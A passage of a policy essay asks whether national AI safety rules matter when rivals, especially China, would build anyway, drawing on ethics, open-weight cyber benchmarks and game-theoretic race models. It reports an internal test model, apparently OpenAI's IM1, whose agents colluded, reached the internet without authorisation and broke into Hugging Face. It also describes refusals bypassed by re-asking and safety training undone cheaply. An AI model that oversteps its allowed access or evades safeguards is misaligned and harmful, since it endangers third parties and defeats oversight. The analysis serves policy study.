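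Alexander had anticipated this combination of views. In his experience, everyone who expected AI to improve itself suddenly also expected people to lose control of it. A lead of a few months isn't worth much if AI is an ordinary technology, but it could be worth a great deal if AI can improve itself explosively, provided the leading country can control what it builds. Justifying the removal of safety rules therefore requires believing that AI will be powerful enough for a few months to be decisive, and safe enough to build in a hurry. These beliefs are compatible, but the evidence for the first makes the second harder to accept.

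Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the model itself. A successful theft would erase an eight-month lead faster than regulation could.

### Which rules does each view allow?

| View of the lead | Rules it allows | Rules it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Leads fade, or AI is an ordinary technology | Any rule whose benefits exceed its costs | Rules that burden users for little benefit |
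| A small lead is decisive, and developers can control the AI | Disclosure, testing, security rules, export controls and short reviews | A halt by one country, or a licence that slows research |
| A small lead is decisive, but nobody can yet control the AI | All of the above, and a halt, ideally with China | Rushing to deploy |

Supporters of the race argument need the middle row, and even that row is compatible with most of what California requires. Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased models, which could make theft harder, and chips that report their location would help stop smuggling. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual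 rate. Legal sales of advanced chips could cut the advantage to about two times. These effects are far larger than his 2% figure for safety rules.

Arbel and Tokson would go further and allow a measured slowing of frontier development and international agreements on military AI. They accept that an American lead is worth having. They want the government to protect it with chips, power plants and data centres, while regulating AI as it regulates medicines or cars.

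## What can a national rule achieve if other countries do not adopt it?

A country can prevent many AI harms on its own, including harm from products sold to its citizens and accidents in its laboratories. It has little power over a criminal abroad who has downloaded a model. The sixth premise, that a rule binding only some developers prevents little, is therefore true of only some harms. In the hardest case, hacking with downloaded models, a rule on American companies can usually only delay the harm by some months. The value of that delay depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

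### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The argument that rivals will build anyway is a version of an excuse that philosophers have debated since the 1970s. *Against Utilitarianism*, by the philosopher Bernard Williams, describes George, a newly qualified chemist with small children, poor health and few job prospects. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their results, would tell George to take it. Williams objected that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do.

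In a 1975 paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. His examples were a scientist working on weapons and Britain's arms sales to South Africa. He pointed out that the excuse would justify almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since someone else will always be willing to do it. But Glover also judged actions by their results, so he couldn't simply dismiss the excuse. He thought it usually fails because people who use it overlook side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do something more useful instead, and can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite.

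Governments also use the excuse that their own restraint would make no difference. Rendall (2015), in *Carbon Leakage and the Argument from No Difference*, traces it through American opposition to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Senator Wendell Ford said that developing countries would make up every ton of emissions that rich countries cut, "and then some". The argument that regulating AI is futile because rivals will build anyway has the same form, with AI labs in place of factories.

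The claim that rivals will build anyway is a prediction that needs evidence. The careers charity 80,000 Hours once encouraged people to ask whether someone else would do their job if they didn't. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it warned that people would need a much more detailed analysis before concluding from this that their own choice matters little.

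### How good is the substitute?

In Williams's example, George's replacement is certain, immediate and better at the job. Chinese AI models don't replace American ones as fully. They arrive months later, which leaves time to prepare. Kimi K3 was also well behind the best American models at hacking when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, and a less capable model does less damage.

A rule can also increase harm by pushing people to a worse substitute. The *Wall Street Journal* argued in 2009 that climate rules would push factories into countries that use energy less efficiently, which might raise total emissions. The same could happen with AI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a few months behind the leading American models in ability but far behind them in safety. If a rule made American chatbots so tiresome that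 people switched to GLM-5.2, they could end up less safe. This is a good objection to rules that drive customers away, but it is weak against rules they would hardly notice, such as a duty to test a model before release.

### Partial reductions count

Suppose a rule prevents an amount of harm *H* from domestic models, and a share *s* of that harm happens anyway through foreign ones. The rule then prevents

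$$H(1 - s)$$

If the rule stops 1,000 frauds but 400 of them are then committed with a foreign model, it has still prevented 600. The argument that regulation is futile holds only if *s*, the share that shifts to foreign models, is close to one. Rendall notes that in many climate studies only a minority of the emissions moved abroad, and that governments can aim their rules at sources that can't relocate, such as cars.

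Glover's paper helps explain when partial reductions are worthless. In one example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would miss a single bean, but together the bandits leave the village with nothing to eat. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the damage. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, also rejects the excuse that a contribution too small to notice does no wrong.

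In some cases, each person's action changes the total amount of harm. Glover contrasts these with elections, where an extra vote changes nothing unless it decides who wins. AI harms include both kinds. Fraud and laboratory accidents are the first kind, because every company that takes more care reduces the total. Access to a dangerous ability is more like an election, because once one sufficiently capable model is free to download, keeping an equally capable one private prevents much less.

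### Duties that don't depend on others

Some philosophers think a country can act wrongly even when its choice changes nothing. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, argues that arms sales insult a regime's victims by treating their interests as unimportant, whether or not another seller would step in. Rendall thinks a country that keeps polluting because others would do so anyway still profits from an injustice, and should use the gains to fight climate change. By the same reasoning, a country whose companies sell AI models that are powerful hacking tools might owe small hospitals help with their security.

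There is also a more ordinary duty. A government wouldn't let local shops sell dangerous toys because foreign websites sell them too.

These arguments give a country reasons to regulate, but they don't show that regulation reduces harm. If a hospital loses its records to a foreign model, the good behaviour of American companies doesn't help it. MacAskill (2014) writes that every moral theory should recognise making a difference as one important consideration. Whether a national rule makes a difference depends on the harm.

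### Which harms can a country prevent by itself?

| Harm | What a national rule can do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users at home | Set conditions for offering a product | People who seek out unapproved foreign services |
| Accidents during a lab's own tests | Require isolation, monitoring and incident reports | Tests in other countries |
| Theft of models | Make developers secure their weights and check their customers | Thieves abroad |
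| Foreign influence operations | Make domestic platforms label or remove the material | The people producing it |
| Misuse of downloaded weights | Punish offenders at home and regulate companies that rent out chips | Offenders abroad with their own hardware |
| Loss of control in a foreign lab | Strengthen defences and restrict chip exports | The lab's own decisions |

China's 2026 campaign against AI misuse is an example of how a country can protect users at home. Its regulators could act against websites and apps in China even if other countries did not adopt the same rules.

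The clearest laboratory accident of the year involved OpenAI. In July, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its production systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) summarises what the two companies later published. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own tests of hacking ability, run with reduced safeguards. It identified an internal research model called IM1 as the main cause, and found that agents had worked together and reached the internet without authorisation.

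IM1 was for internal use only, so a rule about products on sale would not have covered it. An American rule on internal testing could have covered it, for instance by requiring stronger barriers between the test and the internet, and would not have needed China's cooperation. But a French or Japanese regulator could have done almost nothing to prevent the loss of control, because it happened in a foreign lab.

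The nearest public example to theft from 2026 is the copying that Anthropic alleged in February, which involved Claude's answers and not its weights. Closer checks on customers would make such copying harder wherever the copiers live, because the regulator has authority over the company being copied.

Influence operations are harder to stop. A foreign agency that loses access to ChatGPT can write its posts with a downloaded model. A national rule can then act only through the platforms where citizens read the posts, and those platforms must first recognise which posts belong to the operation.

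### How a rule can reach foreign developers

A jurisdiction with a large market can apply its rules to foreign companies, as the European Union does with its AI Act. A foreign developer generally has to appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is almost exactly the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

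A developer that wants European customers has to comply with European rules, and may find it simpler to sell the same tested model everywhere. In that case, a European rule also protects people in Brazil or Kenya, even if their governments have not adopted it.

A national rule works best in a market too valuable for companies to leave. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that companies could leave the United Kingdom if it regulated alone, because its market is limited in size. It also raises the possibility that the Trump administration would treat foreign rules on American models as overreach. A smaller country can reduce the risk of companies leaving by copying the rules of a bigger market, because companies that already comply there would have little extra to do.

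This kind of pressure has little effect on weights that have already been downloaded. The AI Act applies to open-weight models, though it exempts them from some duties if they don't pose systemic risk. Regulating a European bank that uses Kimi K3, or a cloud company that rents it the chips, is easy. But if the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw the model, existing copies would keep working. A developer with no European customers or assets also has little to lose from a fine, and a criminal with a copy would not care whether the model complied.

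The largest models are somewhat easier to regulate because of their size. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips. Most people would have to rent that many, and governments could require the companies renting them out to check their customers. Those checks would do nothing about smaller models. The larger version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, for example, runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

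### Open weights are the hardest case

The argument that regulation is futile is strongest when a dangerous ability appears first in a closed American model and then in a free one. Suppose the United States makes its companies block requests for help with hacking, and some months later a Chinese company releases an equally capable model for anyone to download. Neither government can then take it back.

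In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On a simulated attack against a company network, it matched a model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months suggests that the gap hasn't kept shrinking, although the two organisations' methods may differ.

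Safeguards in the open models made little difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking again. An attacker with the weights can also train the refusals away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B using less than $200 of computing. Another team needed only about 100 examples to undo a model's safety training.

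The open models are cheap to run too. AISI estimated that one long attempt on the simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. (The cheapest model also got less far, so the price of a successful attack may differ less.)

A US ban on American companies publishing model weights looks especially weak, because the best open models are Chinese and attackers would still have them. A US government review concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify such restrictions, and recommended that the government prepare to act if the danger grew. The danger has grown since then, but so has the supply of foreign substitutes. A ban would make more sense if an American company were about to publish a model well beyond what Chinese companies had released.

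Rules on closed models are more useful because those models usually have the most dangerous abilities first. Keeping their safeguards in place limits what a criminal can do until an open model has the same abilities.

Open models may not always catch up on the same schedule. AISI's results cover models from before the large jump in hacking ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it says the results don't predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Developers could also make open models safer before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for models that resist harmful retraining, and for tests that assume an attacker will try it. A national rule could require both, but only of companies within the country's jurisdiction.

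### What are a few months worth?

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get an open model that finds the same ones. The delay doesn't have to be permanent, because a flaw stays fixed once every user has installed the patch.

Commey has worked out when a head start helps. The defender has to put protection in place before the model becomes public, and also before a well-funded attacker gets an equivalent some other way, such as by stealing it. If both take a random amount of time, the chance that the defender succeeds is

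$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Here *τ* is the length of the head start in years, *μ* is the defender's speed and *λ* is the attacker's. The fraction is the defender's chance of finishing before the attacker if time were unlimited. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the model becomes public.

The table applies the formula to the gaps that AISI measured. It uses Commey's illustrative assumption that the attacker needs a little over a year on average.

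| Head start | Defender needs about five months on average | Defender needs a year on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 25% |
| 7 months | 63% | 35% |
| 10 months | 68% | 41% |

With these numbers, speeding up a slow defender helps more than extending the delay, because a slow defender with ten months does worse than a fast one with four. A government that forces companies to hold back a model but does nothing to help hospitals install patches wastes much of the benefit of the delay.

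A delay can even help attackers more than defenders. Commey points out that restricting a model holds back only the people who have no other way to get something similar. A foreign intelligence agency may steal the weights or copy the model's answers, while a small water company waits for permission to use it. Petty criminals have fewer alternatives than spies, so the restriction works better against them. Commey compared four release policies, from tight control to almost unrestricted publication, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each policy came out best under some combinations, so the comparison can't show which policy is best without better data.

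The break-in at Hugging Face, carried out by an American closed model, shows how restrictions can hurt defenders. The company's staff had more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker to analyse. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own servers. This is only one incident, but a rule that demands strict refusals should include an exception that people responding to attacks can get quickly.

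Delay can also help with problems that cannot be patched. Nonzero argued in 2023 that if AI disrupts jobs and public debate more slowly, remedies are more likely to arrive in time. This is plausible, but even harder to measure than progress against hacking. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a short period when threats from open models are still limited enough for societies to prepare deliberately.

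### How to tell whether defenders use the time

Good evidence would come from tracking particular software flaws from discovery to repair. When a closed model first becomes able to exploit a set of serious flaws, researchers could record how long it takes to write, test and install each fix on the machines at risk. They could then count how many machines were still vulnerable on the day an open-weight model gained the same ability.

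Mythos Preview offers a chance to test whether a delay helps defenders. Anthropic gave selected organisations access in April 2026, and if scaling01's forecasts for Chinese models are right, defenders would have roughly nine to 11 months from then. If most hospitals and power companies were still exposed to the flaws Mythos Preview had found when that time ran out, the delay would have achieved little. If the organisations with early access were well protected but everyone else was not, the programme would have been too small.

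The US government has started to build part of the system this requires. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects flaws found with AI, checks them and passes them to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on how quickly flaws are fixed. The number of reports received would be a poor substitute, because attackers can still exploit a reported flaw until someone fixes it.

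Attack records would also help. If successful break-ins rose sharply soon after a capable open-weight model came out, and most used flaws that closed models had found months earlier, defenders probably wasted their head start. A small rise would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the patches worked or that few criminals had tried the new model.

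## Is restraint rational when a rival may not follow?

The argument that restraint is futile assumes that China would build the most dangerous systems whatever the United States did. According to game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, a rational government would race regardless of its rival only if the advantage of coming first outweighed the danger that racing creates. If the danger were greater, its best choice would be to copy its rival, so American restraint could change what China does. On the public evidence, the Chinese government isn't in an all-out race to general AI. It could start one, though, and compliance with an agreement to prevent that would be hard to check.

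### RAND's two-country model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the contest as a single decision in which two countries choose at the same moment whether to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) carefully or to race. Racing means going faster by putting less effort into reducing risks. In the model, exactly one country reaches AGI first.

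Let *A* be the value of being first and *B* the value of being second, which is positive because the technology spreads. Let *x* be the chance that a careful country comes first against one that races, which is less than half. Let *c* be the harm from the added danger, such as a war, a new kind of weapon or an AI that nobody controls. If either country races, both suffer this harm in full.

When both are careful, each has an even chance of coming first and can expect (*A* + *B*)/2. A country gains by breaking away and racing alone if

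$$(1 - x)A + xB - c > \frac{A + B}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad (0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

The left side of the second inequality is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by what coming first is worth. With *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3, it equals 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. The table gives one country's expected payoffs for one danger just below that threshold and one above it.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 2 |
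|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 7 | 7 |
| Races | Careful | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Races | Races | 6 | 5 |
| Careful | Races | 4.8 | 3.8 |

If *c* is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 6, although both would get 7 if neither raced. In this prisoner's dilemma, the race argument's second premise is true, because a rational rival races regardless.

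If *c* is 2, a country does best by being careful when its rival is careful (7 against 6.2) and by racing when its rival races (5 against 3.8). This is a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable, but both countries prefer mutual caution. The second premise is false here because each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

In both columns, a country whose rival is racing does better by 1.2 if it races too. The danger doesn't affect this comparison because the country bears *c* either way. So the model supports the claim that America must race if China does, as long as China really is racing.

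It supports them less when the question is an ordinary safety rule. Cutting a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 30% is a drastic sacrifice, more like a long halt than a testing requirement. If a rule cut the chance only to 49%, the loss from keeping it against a rival that races would be 0.06 instead of 1.2, and preventing a little harm at home would be enough to justify it.

### If a second racer adds danger

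The assumption that one racer creates all the danger is doubtful. Abraham and colleagues suggest changing it in future work but don't do so themselves, so the calculation that follows is not theirs.

Suppose a second racer lowers payoffs by a further *d*. The payoff from mutual racing is then 7 − *c* − *d*, while the payoff from being careful against a racer is still 5.8 − *c*. Caution is the better reply to a racer whenever *d* is more than 1.2. Combining this threshold with the earlier one gives four cases.

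| | *c* below 1.2 | *c* above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| *d* below 1.2 | Race whatever the rival does | Copy the rival |
| *d* above 1.2 | Do the opposite of the rival | Be careful whatever the rival does |

The bottom-left case is the game of chicken, in which a country that convinces its rival it will race can frighten the rival into holding back. This situation is unpleasant because it gives both countries a reason to look reckless.

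The size of *d* depends on where the danger comes from. If only the first AGI can cause a catastrophe, a second racer adds little except pressure to hurry. But if every hurried laboratory can have its own accident, two racers are roughly twice as dangerous as one, and *d* is about equal to *c*. Only two cases then remain: below 1.2 a country should always race, and above 1.2 it should never race, even against a rival that does. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in one company's own tests, which suggests that at least some of the danger adds up in this way.

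### When one country is ahead

The RAND model treats the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one of them be ahead in the contest for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Each country either races or pauses to work on safety. In this model, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone if the winner raced and none if it paused.

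Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe has to be before pausing becomes the better choice. The table gives this threshold as a multiple of the value of winning safely, assuming that the winner takes everything and that both countries have a fairly good idea of what superintelligence requires.

| Position | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
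| Ahead (wins 88% of the time if both make the same choice) | At any cost | 1.4 |
| Behind (wins 12% of the time) | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A clear leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the follower has more reason to gamble. If a catastrophe is two or three times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". In that case, restraint would still be in America's interest even though its rival would not reciprocate.

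This result depends on what "pause" means. In the model, a country that pauses while level with a racing rival still wins 18% of the time, so "pausing" means working slowly and carefully. A country that stopped completely could not win, and stopping would not reduce the 15% risk from the rival's system. The argument therefore supports safety rules better than it supports a halt by one country. The 15% figure comes from surveys in which AI researchers guessed the chance of very bad outcomes, which nobody can measure.

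Roussel and colleagues also think governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, which would make a mutual pause more likely. Their evidence is thin, and none of it measures what Chinese leaders believe. It consists mostly of open letters, American opinion polls and government steps taken in 2023 and 2024, including Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump later revoked.

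### How much trust does restraint need?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumption, shared by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that this assumption is a strong reason not to race. A nuclear-armed rival that expects the United States to gain that advantage has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. The few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country's institutions, including Congress and the courts.

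They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint against a racer 0. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Restraint is then worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better whenever *q* is above one in nine. With RAND's numbers the general rule is

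$$q > \frac{(0.5 - x)(A - B)}{c}$$

which gives 60% if *c* is 2 and 30% if *c* is 4. The more dangerous racing is, the less a country needs to trust its rival before holding back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough.

Their numbers are invented, though, and a government that trusts its own engineers would rate racing alone much higher than 2. Much of the disagreement about racing is about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman also show how a government can agree that the danger is serious and still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't race, and they consider the two outcomes equally bad. Racing then looks safer to them. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10%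 would reverse the choice, even if some chance of cheating remained.

Trust can also grow over time, because governments make this decision repeatedly. In RAND's repeated version of the game, two countries can agree to be careful and threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. This threat can keep both careful even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as AGI is probably many rounds away and careful development benefits them more in the meantime than a permanent race would. The threat becomes less effective as AGI gets closer, because a country that cheats might win before any punishment begins. If AI is now speeding up its own development, fewer rounds remain to build trust.

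### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is bad even for a country that cares only about itself. They start with a standard prisoner's dilemma and revise it twice.

| Outcome for one country | Starting view | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
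| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They count nuclear war among the dangers of racing. AI might find an enemy's hidden submarines, or leaders might fear that it could, and either would tempt a country to strike first. They also think racing would damage safety research. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that better AI also makes better safety research possible. That is true of technical problems, but better AI won't do much to speed up a settlement between Washington and Beijing.

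They doubt the prize because the country that comes first may not be able to dominate the others. A rival could steal the model, sabotage the data centres or stay close enough behind to defend itself. The political scientist James Fearon gives another reason in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even a very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared country's nuclear weapons, because the attacker could never test such an attack and the defender could use decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, coming second is more bearable. Raising *B* from 4 to 8 in the RAND example cuts the threshold from 1.2 to 0.4, which turns even the *c* = 1 case into a coordination game.

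In the last column of the table, racing never does worse than holding back. Both score 3 if the rival holds back, and racing scores 1 against 0 if the rival races. Racing is no longer the dominant strategy, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, but this proves less than they suggest. Their argument depends on their next claim, that one country's racing makes the other's more likely. They argue that a government that races convinces its rival that restraint is hopeless, while one that holds back can still use negotiation or threats. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no government is in that situation.

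One possible threat is mutual assured AI malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Each power would sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they worry that a government could bomb a data centre because of a mistaken report. The scheme would also stop working once better methods made huge data centres unnecessary.

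### The case for going faster

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the belief behind most calls to race, which it names the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect self-improving AI to turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. They also expect the leader to keep control of its AI and to be able to disarm everyone else with little loss to itself.

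Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2024. He thought the United States should get well ahead of China and then spend part of its lead on safety. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States would offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept common safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. This argument is more careful than a simple call for speed because it explains how the United States would use its lead.

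In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Matthew Rendall object to the plan for America to seek a decisive advantage in AI. China would have to let America approach that advantage without going to war, and then accept American terms. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. Above all, the plan needs a government that wants to use its lead for safety, and Trump's response to the slowdown that AI companies requested in September 2026 suggests that his government doesn't.

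Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, gives a different reason for speed. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when no government knows how close its rivals are. She compares it to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI sooner would leave less time for a fatal mistake, and AGI could then help leaders by simulating how an enemy would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

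Kreps wants development to be open as well as fast, with rivals able to see test results and roughly how much computing power each project uses. Racing tends to destroy that openness, and she acknowledges that a country that reveals its progress while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage. She also expected AGI in 15 to 30 years, which leaves a long murky period to shorten. If AI is improving as fast as METR's November estimate implies, that period may be short even if no one tries to speed up development.

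In the same collection, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues that speed is the danger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their published policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage writes that outside testers sometimes used to get months with a new model, but by 2025 they often got days or weeks. Better testing methods could explain some of that change. But companies were still releasing models with faults that more testing could have caught. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

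Brundage has the better evidence because he can point to things companies have already done, while the benefits Kreps describes depend on a machine that doesn't exist and on rivals believing its forecasts. Openness about progress may not make a race safer either. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams take more risks when they know how close their competitors are. Governments would probably help more by showing that they are keeping an agreement than by publishing their latest model's scores.

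### Is China racing to AGI?

In his Wire China article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He reports elsewhere that neither official rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment shows that China is racing to AGI.

Several other facts fit his view. A state that thought world domination was at stake would be unlikely to let its best laboratories publish their models, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do. It would probably restrict its researchers' travel and pool its scarce chips in one national project, but China's chips are spread across many competing companies. Chinese AI also attracts far less private investment than American AI, although it gets state money too.

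Some evidence suggests that China might not match American restraint. In 2025, Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute cited this as proof that an American moratorium would hand China an advantage. The plan is a large Chinese company's goal rather than a government programme, but Beijing could adopt it later. The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 also cover its most capable unpublished models, so the state has begun to treat them as strategic assets.

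The papers that deny that China is racing are not independent of each other. *Against racing to AGI* and the 2026 paper co-written with Rendall share two authors, and both rely heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh. Much of the evidence they cite also predates the jump in AI hacking ability in April 2026, which might have changed the Chinese government's views. Outsiders would also find it hard to detect a secret programme. The public record is good evidence that China was not in an all-out race in 2025, but weaker evidence about the end of 2026.

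Washington's behaviour is also inconsistent with an all-out race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the US has relaxed its rules on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

If China does value being first less than America does, the RAND model shows that America can lose by being unable to commit to caution in advance. (This example is again not RAND's own.) Keep the American values at 10 and 4, with *c* at 1 and *x* at 0.3, but suppose that China values being first at only 6 and being second at 4. China gets 5 from mutual caution and 4.4 from racing alone, so it would stay careful if America did. If America races, China gets 4 by racing and 3.6 by holding back, so it races too, and America gets 6. If America could commit to caution before China chose, China would follow and America would get 7.

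In that situation, the American belief that China will race regardless makes China race. Avoiding the race is difficult because China would have to believe the American commitment to restraint, and the United States would always be tempted by the 7.2 it could get by breaking that commitment.

### Could anyone check an agreement?

Arms control needs enough openness to catch cheating but not so much that inspectors learn other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think it explains why arms control is so rare. Checking compliance is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the technology behind it isn't used throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put it in a "dead zone" for arms control.

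Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an exception, because it would need enormous data centres that are visible in satellite images. Their argument was more convincing in 2024, before Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. At the efficiency of South Korea's A.X K1, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need roughly 23,000 Nvidia H200 chips for six months (about 100 million chip-hours). Those chips would draw 35 to 46 megawatts, 2% to 3% of the power that SemiAnalysis thinks restricted Nvidia chips in China already use. Satellite images can show a data centre of that size, but not whether its chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

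Inspectors would therefore need several kinds of evidence. Manufacturers' records show how many chips exist, and electricity use shows how heavily they are being used. Whistleblowers can report secret projects. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed checking what the chips are used for by having them save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could later rerun a small part of the declared training to see whether it leads from one snapshot to the next.

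All of this works best for chips that inspectors know about. If smuggling into China is as widespread as SemiAnalysis thinks, sales records would miss a large share of China's chips. Huawei's chips would also need the same monitoring features as Nvidia's, and better training methods would keep lowering the number of chips a country needs to cheat. Still, a country that requires only 30% or 60% confidence in its rival doesn't need to find every chip.

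An agreement also needs a penalty for breaking it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that leaders may be unwilling to threaten force, but adds that anyone worried enough to hold back their own developers would probably be willing to enforce the deal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions but admit there are few concrete proposals.

### Earlier restraint and the diplomacy of 2026

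Rivals have limited dangerous technologies before, with mixed results. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles and let inspectors watch. But missiles are easy to count, and both countries had more than enough other weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer match for AI because biological laboratories, like AI, can have peaceful or military uses. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after signing it.

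Some cooperation doesn't require trust. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends sharing research on controlling AI for the same reason. This seems the most practical of the proposals, though some safety research also makes AI more useful, and a government might want to keep that part secret.

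The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was useful but easy to make, since neither leader wanted to give up that power, and it did not limit the training of AI models.

The RAND model assumes that governments decide how fast their companies develop AI. In September 2026, however, the leading American companies asked for limits, and the two governments that could have imposed them objected.

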